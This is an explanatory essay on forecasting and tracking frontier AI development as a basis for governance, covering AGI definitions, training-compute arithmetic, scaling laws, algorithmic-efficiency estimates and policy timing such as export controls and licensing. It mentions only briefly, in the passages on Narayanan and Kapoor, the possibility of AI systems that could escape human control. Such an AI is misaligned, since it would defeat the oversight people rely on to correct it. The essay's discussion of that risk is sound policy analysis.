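# Forecasting and Tracking Advanced AI Projects as a Basis for Governance

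## What is meant by forecasting and tracking AI projects?

Forecasting and tracking are two ways of learning about AI systems that nobody has built yet, or that only their builders have seen. Forecasting means stating probabilities for what AI will be able to do, and by when. Tracking means continuously observing who is building what, with which resources and with what results. An AI project is an organised effort by a company, a state or the two together to build the most capable AI systems. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic each run one. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the work of an international panel that reports every five years. The panel found frontier development concentrated among a small number of US and Chinese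 actors.

### HLMI and AGI

Forecasting a date requires a defined event. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a 2016 survey, defined it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used the same words. The fuller wording in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." By this definition, HLMI arrives when machines could do all the work, even if no employer has bought one yet. Actual use could come much later. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives only even odds that less than ten years will pass between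 AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more familiar but looser term. It roughly means AI that does most or all intellectual work at human level or above, but each forecaster sets an exact test. The test in the Astral Codex Ten post is the 90% of knowledge-work jobs just mentioned. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them answered that such a system already exists. The poll is too small to reveal much about the field as a whole, but it is hard to quote a single date for AGI when a fifth of the respondents think it has already arrived.

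The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. This is odd, since a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to fill every job, and the team that ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. A forecast date is therefore of little use to a government unless it comes with a definition of what AI must be able to do by then.

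### How developers make a frontier model

Most frontier systems are built around a model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters are arbitrary at the start, so the output is nonsense. Researchers choose the design, gather data (text, computer code, images) and begin a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work through the data piece by piece. For a language model, the chips calculate the model's prediction of the next fragment of text, compare it with the actual fragment, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

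After this initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, a stage they call post-training. Running the model for users also requires chips. Some newer models work through several possible answers before settling on one, which takes more computing for each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to work after initial training, including this extra computing at the time of use. Larger initial training runs also continue to help.

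"Compute" is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. The total number of steps gives the size of a training run. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip.) The sum is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

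To illustrate with round numbers, if a site has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A run of that size is realistic. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* cites the Safety Report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

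FLOP measure effort, though, rather than ability. Two training runs with the same FLOP can produce models of quite different quality if one team has better data or methods. A count of training FLOP also leaves out the compute a model uses after training, when people run it, and that omission has become more serious. The panel whose work Smith summarises found that the strategy of training with ever more compute and data was running into limits on both, and that developers were shifting towards using more compute when the model is run.

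### Why each needs the other

The imaginary site of 100,000 chips also shows how forecasting and tracking fit together. Suppose an observer tracking AI projects learns that a company has just switched the site on. That fact alone reveals very little about what the company's AI will be able to do. Now suppose researchers forecast from earlier models that AI will find and exploit software flaws without help at a training size of around 10^27 FLOP. If the company uses the whole site for one training run, it will need about 290 days to reach that size. By combining the forecast with the tracking, the observer can estimate the earliest date the company could have an AI with this ability.

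Tracking also helps forecasting. The researchers could form their expectation only because somebody had recorded the size and results of earlier runs. The observer can then use their forecast to decide what to look for next, namely any site large enough to do the same job in three months. When the company finishes its model and testers examine it, the researchers can check the result against the expected relation between compute and ability, and must correct that relation if the result doesn't fit.

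### Dafoe's research agenda

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an early and detailed plan for this kind of work in *AI Governance* (2018). He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory sees a chance, with a big push, of reaching superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in strategic fields, which might include cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering or AI research itself. He then asked what laboratories, governments and the public would need to have learned beforehand. He compared the whole problem to building a city, which requires people to settle what a good city is, handle quarrels between builders and residents, and know the price and strength of steel. Measuring, modelling and forecasting AI progress corresponded to the last of these tasks.

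Dafoe started with measurement, naming five plausible key inputs: compute, talent, data, insight and money. Some are harder to count than others, and insight has no unit, so he asked whether researchers could find workable proxies. He wanted the figures broken down by organisation and country, showing how much of each input an actor held and how quickly that amount was changing. A world total could show that progress was likely, but not where. He singled out China as poorly understood and potentially pivotal. He also wanted to know each organisation's legal structure, goals and way of choosing leaders.

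The next job was to build models that link inputs to progress. The easiest method is to extend a steady trend in one input. Dafoe cited an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI that the compute in leading training runs had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous five years, which is about elevenfold a year. He said such extrapolation depends on the trend continuing and on the input translating into outcomes that people care about. He also cited a finding that the computing power a dollar could buy had recently doubled only every three to five years. This suggests that the growth came mostly from developers using more chips or running them for longer, rather than from cheaper chips, so tracking chip prices alone would have missed most of it.

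A more ambitious model would treat AI progress as economists treat the output of a factory, as a function of several inputs at once. Dafoe called this the AI production function. Such a model should indicate how far performance rises with extra data or compute, how quickly an actor can buy what it lacks, and how easily a newcomer can enter or leapfrog. It should also give warning of sudden jumps, which he illustrated with a deliberately crude formula:

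progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Here the scarcest of three inputs sets the level of progress. If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. If X then rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. X might be a new algorithm, and Y a large stock of chips that other work has been using. Real inputs can partly replace one another, so real jumps should be less abrupt. But the formula shows why he wanted all five inputs measured, because an observer who watched only the chips would see nothing unusual before the jump.

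Dafoe wanted forecasts to combine these measurements and models with expert judgment. He criticized existing practice, in which experts made occasional predictions, nobody calculated how accurate they were, and the experts perhaps revised their views informally. He wanted explicit theories that each made many comparable predictions, which researchers could check against events. His example was a model that predicts how long it will take AI to beat people at a given task, based on AI's past performance and the trend in inputs. He thought even a failed model would be useful as "hard evidence of our ignorance". He added that good forecasting targets must also meet certain criteria.

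### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

Dafoe wrote mainly for researchers and funders, and his agenda consists largely of questions. It left open who would collect the figures year after year. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should do this. They argued that governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by consulting experts occasionally, which was too slow. Facial recognition and convincing fake video had caught policymakers off guard, even though researchers had worked on the underlying methods for over a decade.

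Whittlestone and Clark based their proposal on a distinction between measurement, which means gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to detect changes. They explained it with facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results, partly because companies keep updating their systems and a year-old test may not apply to the current version.

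Governments would monitor systems already in use for bias, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and possible misuse. They would also track capabilities still in development by counting publications in each research area, recording scores on standard tests, and estimating from research papers how much compute, data and money a result had required. For fields especially important to a country, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software, officials would assess how close the technology was to practical use. They would pay for new measures where no good ones existed, as in robotics, where physical tests are expensive and hard to compare between laboratories.

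All this would begin with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy problem. Whittlestone and Clark listed eight.

| Policy problem | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Harmful bias in models | Find out which groups existing datasets leave out, and fund new data to fill the gaps |
| National competitiveness in AI | Analyse publications and technical results to find strengths and weaknesses |
| Progress in fields that matter for policy, such as industrial robots | Hold competitions whose results measure it |
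| Slow commercial application | Fund better methods of assessment in commercially important areas |
| Changes in people's jobs | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks |
| Harm from AI systems | Keep a national record of concrete cases |
| Spread of AI through the economy | Monitor adoption in each sector, for instance by counting systems in use |
| Whom to regulate, and where to intervene | Monitor each actor's share of talent, data, computing resources and the means to produce them |

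Only the last of these pilots is about projects in the sense used here. It is close to Dafoe's measurement exercise, but its purpose is to help a regulator, which needs to know who holds the inputs before it can decide whom to regulate. Most of the other pilots concern products and their effects.

Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to gain both information and influence. The information would help officials compare their country with others and direct research money, for instance towards a field that publishes many papers but makes little progress on its benchmarks. It would also give them early warning of new capabilities. Whittlestone and Clark argued that the compute used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so a government that knows where large amounts of compute are in use can guess who is about to produce a highly capable system.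 Governments would gain influence by publishing results. A public ranking of systems by fairness or energy use would give companies a reason to compete on it, much as efficiency labels do for household appliances. Governments would also acquire staff who understand the technology, which Whittlestone and Clark thought might prove more useful than any single measurement. Without such a scheme, they predicted harmful deployments that officials lacked the tools to address, rushed and ill-informed laws after each surprise, and private measurement bodies that served commercial interests.

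They also saw a risk that a government might set up a measurement office whose figures never reached decision-makers. The plan therefore called for small pilots, each with a known user inside government.

Another weakness of Whittlestone and Clark's plan is the limited access it asks for. They would generally limit governments to what an ordinary customer can obtain, without privileged access to a company's internal work, though for security matters they allowed for classified data and confidential exchanges with industry. Customer access is enough to test a facial recognition product for bias but not to follow a project, because customers cannot test a model that its developer has not released. Published research, the plan's other main source, also covers less of the work that matters most. According to the latest AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reported, frontier companies publish less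 and less at the leading research venues from which the survey draws its respondents.

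## Why does it matter when advanced AI comes and who builds it?

Governments need time to prepare for a technology they don't yet understand. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, officials would have to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and draft legal powers flexible enough for systems nobody has seen before they could regulate very powerful AI competently. All this takes years, so Winter and Bullock expect a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable to miss its chance to respond proportionately.

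### Lead times

If a measure takes L years to prepare and AI with the relevant ability arrives in T years, officials must begin preparing within T − L years. For example, if preparation takes five years and the AI arrives in eight, they have three years to decide. If the AI arrives in four, they are already a year late and should look for a quicker measure.

Governments may not get the long notice that would solve the problem. The laboratory in Dafoe's scenario had 6 to 24 months' notice. Even if it had told the government on the first day, officials would have needed to start a five-year programme at least three years earlier, on weaker evidence, to have it ready in time.

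Many useful measures are slow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years of legislative and administrative work. International agreements can take longer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, an inspection agency and even military confrontation. Safety research may take the longest. Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers catastrophe the likely result of the present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid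 Extinction*, they want the world to build the ability to halt frontier development, and think researchers might then need decades to learn how to resume it safely. People who think the technical problem is easier will expect a shorter wait.

Lawmakers who start early may write rules for a technology that then develops differently. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping and became mostly obsolete almost at once, when personal computers arrived. Such rules are also hard to undo. Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments hire experts and obtain information now, but leave detailed restrictions until they know what they are restricting. A wrong forecast would then do less harm, but governments would still need a forecast to decide how soon to prepare. Winter and Bullock's case assumes a real possibility of AI as transformative as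 the industrial revolution within ten years, and someone who was sure it was fifty years away would have little reason to hurry.

### Builders and instruments

A government that knew exactly when advanced AI would arrive would still need to know who was building it to choose the right policy instrument. If the leading projects belong to companies on its own territory, it can use ordinary law to demand information, set security standards or require a licence. Barnett and Scher call the present arrangement, in which companies lead and the state intervenes little, "Light-Touch". They expect it to end once AI becomes strategically important.

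The state could end up building AI itself. In what Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain control of its development worldwide. A law written for companies might then not cover the most important project. Barnett and Scher's worries about such a project include war with other countries and a seizure of power by the people in charge, and a licensing office could do little about either.

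Domestic law has even less reach when the leading project is abroad. A government can restrict chip sales to the country hosting it, which may slow the project, or it can negotiate. Barnett and Scher favour an international agreement that gives states the technical and legal means to stop frontier development together. They also describe a more hostile arrangement, in which states hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This would work only if rivals could see each other's progress, so the projects' security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. That balance seems very hard to maintain deliberately.

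Restraining one AI developer achieves little if many others can build the same thing. Kapoor and Narayanan believe we are already close to that situation. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, and they would rather spend money on defence. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. Such defences help regardless of who the attacker is or which model they used.

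How early a government must start also depends on which policy instrument it needs. Suppose a law on domestic companies takes two years and a treaty takes ten. If a government planning a domestic law discovers that it needs a treaty because its main concern is a foreign project, it has to start eight years earlier than planned, even if the forecast for advanced AI stays the same.

### When a forecast changes the decision

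Suppose a measure costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100. The government could also wait and start when the danger is clearer. Starting now helps only if the need arises before a later start could have been finished. If p is the chance of that happening, it pays to start now when

p × 100 > 10, that is, when p is above 10%.

One forecaster puts p at 20% and another at 60%. The first expects that starting now would avert a loss of 20, and the second expects it would avert a loss of 60. Both figures exceed the cost, so both forecasters can support the measure while they still disagree about AI.

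If the measure instead costs 40, the threshold rises to 40%. The first forecaster expects to spend 40 to save 20, and objects. The second expects to spend 40 to save 60, and wants to begin at once. Knowing which of them is right would now be very valuable. At a cost of 90, they would agree again, this time to do nothing. Forecasts therefore matter most for measures that are costly but not extremely so, where the threshold falls among the probabilities that serious people hold.

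This p depends both on the chance that AGI arrives by some date and on how long a late start would take, so a government that finds a faster way to carry out the same measure has less reason to begin early. Sarma and colleagues argue that technical staff and laboratories for testing AI would strengthen a country whenever AGI came. If those benefits are worth 6, the net cost of the first measure is 4, and a 4% chance would justify it. Leaving those benefits aside, if the measure would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%, and the first forecaster is indifferent.

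The decision then depends on how large one thinks the loss is. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation that doesn't hinder innovation. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. That is literally true only if the benefit is worth 20,000 times the cost. In the example above it is worth only ten times the cost, so a 5% chance would not be enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify almost any precaution, since nearly every expense looks small beside a catastrophe. They add that regulation has costs that nobody can count, such as research that was never begun, or start-ups that couldn't afford the paperwork and left the market to larger rivals. A law with an administrative budget of 10 may therefore really cost 40.

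Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. This difficulty is serious, because adding a third forecaster at 0.5% to the example would make even the measure costing 10 controversial.

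They also doubt that anyone can tell whether some measures would reduce the loss or increase it. If a measure allows only a few companies to build powerful AI, much of the economy will rely on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them will affect all its users at once. A measure that increases the loss can't be justified, however likely it is that advanced AI will arrive early. The calculation can show which disagreements about dates are worth settling, but only after people have agreed that the measure would work.

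### Does governance need forecasts at all?

Forecasting and tracking are much more necessary for some AI policies than for others, though their supporters sometimes call them a prerequisite for governing AI. Better information is certainly needed. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that decision-makers often know too little to see where they should intervene or to judge which option would work.

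| Policy | Does it need a date? | Does it need a list of builders? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Roughly. Any delay is useful only if it comes before the other side has the capability | Yes. Officials must know whose progress depends on imported chips |
| Licences for developers | Roughly. The law must be in force before the first model that should need a licence | Yes, or at least a rule that identifies them |
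| Negotiated pause | Yes. Talks must finish before the capability arrives | Yes. A builder outside the agreement could overtake the rest |
| Emergency plans | No. An event can deserve a plan even if its date is unknown | Only for contacts at the projects |
| Worker support | Roughly, for building the system. Payments can follow actual job losses | No |
| General safety research | No | No |

Emergency plans and general research can go ahead with almost no forecast, and they cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Export controls, licences and a pause require at least a rough idea of when advanced AI will arrive and a good idea of who is building it. Because these policies restrict particular people, a government also has to explain whom it is restricting and why it must act now. Forecasting and tracking can fairly be called a prerequisite for these restrictions, but not for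 AI governance as a whole.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can base their support for workers on job losses and falling wages, which they can measure. They admit, however, that this assumes change will take years. If AI replaced a large share of office workers quickly, new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help. This is why the table lists a rough date as a requirement for building the support system, even though the first payment can wait.

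Security officials sometimes need to know who is building advanced AI but not when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues observe that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if its developer never sells it. Officials can act at that point without having predicted it, but they need access to the model before release and people who can test it. They can't arrange either without knowing which companies to approach.

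### Planning without a reliable date

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to rely mainly on measures that make sense in any future. They think experts will keep disagreeing about whether AI is an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity, or something that could escape human control. Compromising between these views won't help, because some measures suited to one future do harm in the other. For example, publishing powerful models for anyone to use spreads the means of defence and limits the power of large companies, but it would be reckless if those models could become uncontrollable.

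"AI as Normal Technology" recommends "no regret" policies, including a free press, more technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and defences against known risks. It more cautiously recommends some policies, such as open releases and more competition, that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superhuman system harder to control. Governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently.

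This is good advice, but following it requires some forecasting and tracking. An early warning system is a form of tracking, and governments can't change course when AI develops differently than expected unless somebody is watching how it develops. The willingness to try open releases now also rests on an expectation about the future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference on the same work, Narayanan forecasts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades," and he may be right.

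Kapoor and Narayanan add to their case against restrictions in a follow-up essay. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable, they argue, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck in their view, so a government that wanted to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities would have to license models and control what researchers publish. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear of criminals, then gave way, and that encryption went on to make online banking possible. Supporters of export controls can reply that chips are a physical bottleneck of sorts. Kapoor and Narayanan accept controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt they cause more than a few months' delay.

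A few months could still be valuable if defenders had nearly finished their work, but would help little if they had hardly started, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge is often the case. Their preferred approach, spreading defences across society, takes a long time to put in place because it needs money from legislators and cooperation between agencies, which they think the US federal government does badly.

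Another answer to uncertainty is to help governments respond faster. Danzig (2011), in *Driving in the Dark*, wrote for the US defence establishment, which was buying equipment to last decades based on predictions about future wars. He pointed out that American planners in 1990 foresaw neither the breakup of the Soviet Union nor the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. Danzig thought timing was especially hard to predict. Europeans had discussed the possibility of a great war for decades before 1914, yet the bond market barely moved in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

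Danzig wanted planners to keep forecasting but to assume that their long-term forecasts would probably fail. They could prepare for this by making some decisions much faster, delaying others until more was known, and buying adaptable equipment. In Iraq, buried bombs caused at least half of American deaths between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for better-protected vehicles. No one could have predicted in 2003 exactly which bombs soldiers would face in 2007, but a faster system wouldn't have needed that prediction. Danzig contrasted this with a military research programme that had shown it could make a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, an ability that spares planners from having to guess the next virus years ahead.

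In the worked example, Danzig's remedy lowers p, because less can go wrong before a measure that was started late is finished. It could help a great deal with AI where a government controls the whole process, such as hiring testers or issuing emergency rules under powers it already holds. But a government cannot speed up another country's decisions on a treaty or order a scientific discovery by a certain date. It still has to decide on these slow measures in advance, and Danzig's evidence suggests it will often get the timing wrong.

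Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They say forecasts of AGI, which their sources have moved markedly earlier in recent years, should shape a set of scenarios rather than become a single date that everyone plans around. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be terrible, and governments could treat an early arrival of AGI the same way. Danzig, however, had already written that scenarios are useful for testing a strategy but don't supply one, and that any small selection of them is arbitrary.

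Sarma and colleagues also consider whether preparing too late would be more harmful than preparing too early. A government that prepares in the 2020s for AI that comes in 2050 will have paid early for testing facilities and experts that are useful anyway. But if it prepares for 2050 and the AI comes in the early 2030s, it may face dangerous systems with no safeguards. They don't think this justifies every precaution, because badly designed rules can also do lasting damage. They would start with measures that are useful in most scenarios. For security, they recommend planning for the earlier of the plausible dates, because being caught unprepared could do far more harm than building test facilities too soon.

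That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but Sarma and colleagues go too far when they say that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has "limited operational consequence". A government that begins a three-year programme in 2026 will finish it in time if AGI arrives in 2030, but not if it arrives in 2027. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right, and that governments should therefore prioritise what they can do quickly.

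They also explain why officials so often ignore forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether any decision would change that chance. They would prefer that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how far the expected date would move if investment fell or a government changed its strategy. To answer such a question about export controls, a forecaster has to know how much of AI progress depends on chips.

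## Which inputs drive AI progress?

By the usual calculation, growth in computing power accounts for roughly half of recent AI progress, and better methods and data for the rest. Developers also need money, skilled people to find those methods, and electricity to run the chips. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure most of these inputs, and they have since published figures for nearly all of them, though some figures are much better than others.

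The *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects public evidence on models and chips, covers compute and cost as of November 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compiles what is known about staff and research spending.

| Input | Measure | Latest growth per year | Publisher and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
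| Compute | FLOP in the largest language-model training runs | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | Epoch AI. Few companies have disclosed details since 2024 |
| Algorithms | Compute needed for a fixed capability | Perhaps 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | Epoch AI. One researcher's best guess from poor data |
| Data | Size of training datasets | 2.5× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ignores quality |
| People | Staff at frontier companies | 2–3× | Cunningham and colleagues. Includes staff who do no research |
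| Money | Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | Epoch AI. An outside estimate, not company accounts |
| Electricity | Power capacity of a site | No settled rate; the largest are near one gigawatt | Epoch AI. Capacity is not the same as use |

### Counting compute

Chips in a training run don't sustain the peak speed that their makers publish, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An outsider who starts from the published speed must therefore add one factor to the sum, the share of peak capacity that the developer manages to use:

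training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the developer uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the training run would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider may know the number of chips fairly well but usually has to guess the percentage of capacity used and the length of the run. If the true figures were 30% and 60 days, the total would be half as large.

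Analysts can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, if the developer publishes both. In standard designs, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, the small fragment of text or other data that a model processes as a unit. Training a model of 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

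Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 5× a year. That annual rate is well below the 11× that Dafoe cited in 2018. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well have followed, but Cunningham and colleagues found little public data on training compute after 2024, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

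Most of the growth in compute has come from spending. The cost of the largest runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for the period since 2010, over which compute grew an average of 4.4-fold a year. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

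### Scaling laws

Developers keep buying compute because its effect on a language model is unusually regular. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources used in training. A simple version is

L = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is the model's error in predicting text and C is training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Researchers find A and a by fitting the formula to real runs. Because a is small, returns diminish quickly. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute.

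A developer must also divide its compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model found that size and data should grow in proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the parameters and the data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the OpenAI team's recommendation was wrong partly because its models were small. Forecasters risk the same error when they extend a scaling law to training runs far larger than those it was fitted to.

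A model's error in predicting text is also a poor measure of what it can do for people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By the paper's central estimate, ten times the compute adds 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

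### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. A method that cuts the requirement to a third has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and compute contributes 59% of that growth. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold, and compute's share falls to 47%. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the two gains multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates lower compute growth, at fourfold a year, but still treats tenfold overall growth as the low end of published estimates.

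These numbers give a rough estimate of how long export controls could delay a dangerous ability. If the ability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, a developer whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year reaches it in 2.6 years. If export controls halve the annual growth of its training compute, from 5× to 2.5×, the developer needs 3.4 years, a delay of a little over ten months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the same controls cause a delay of only about six months. The value of the policy therefore depends on how fast efficiency grows, which nobody knows well.

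Efficiency matters even more to a developer whose budget has stopped growing. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) models this case. Without efficiency gains, ten years of constant spending buys ten years' worth of compute at today's rate. If efficiency doubles every two years, the same spending buys about 89 years' worth. If it doubles every 16 months, the historical pace in image recognition, the spending buys about 346 years' worth.

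### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models from different dates, which requires knowing each model's capability and training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold gain per year, and most later work quoted this figure.

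One of that paper's authors has since described its weaknesses in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. The paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and the essay accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" gives a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues first compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each built with one set of methods and data, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the rise in frontier capability and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The result implied that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

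The result of this calculation depends on how much extra compute improves capability. The less it does, the more of the improvement better methods must explain. The LLaMA 2 family implied a gain of 4× a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is from no gain to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest well-known estimate. It covers a different kind of progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, the author fitted a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The author expected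 a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catch-up of this kind is probably faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can learn from what the leader did. But each line rests on only a few models, and the Epoch AI essay notes that the same method has occasionally produced absurd rates such as 30,000× a year. Newer models may also do better on tests because their developers trained them with those tests in mind. Many of them use more compute when answering, so comparing only training compute overstates the gain in efficiency.

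The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain. They took a small transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten.

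Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of several sizes with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The researchers extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

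If these findings are right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions has come from developers buying more chips, which increased the benefits of a few old ideas. The export-control calculation above would then understate the delay, because slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in efficiency. Small developers would also gain much less from published methods than large ones. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the conclusion depends on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the tests.

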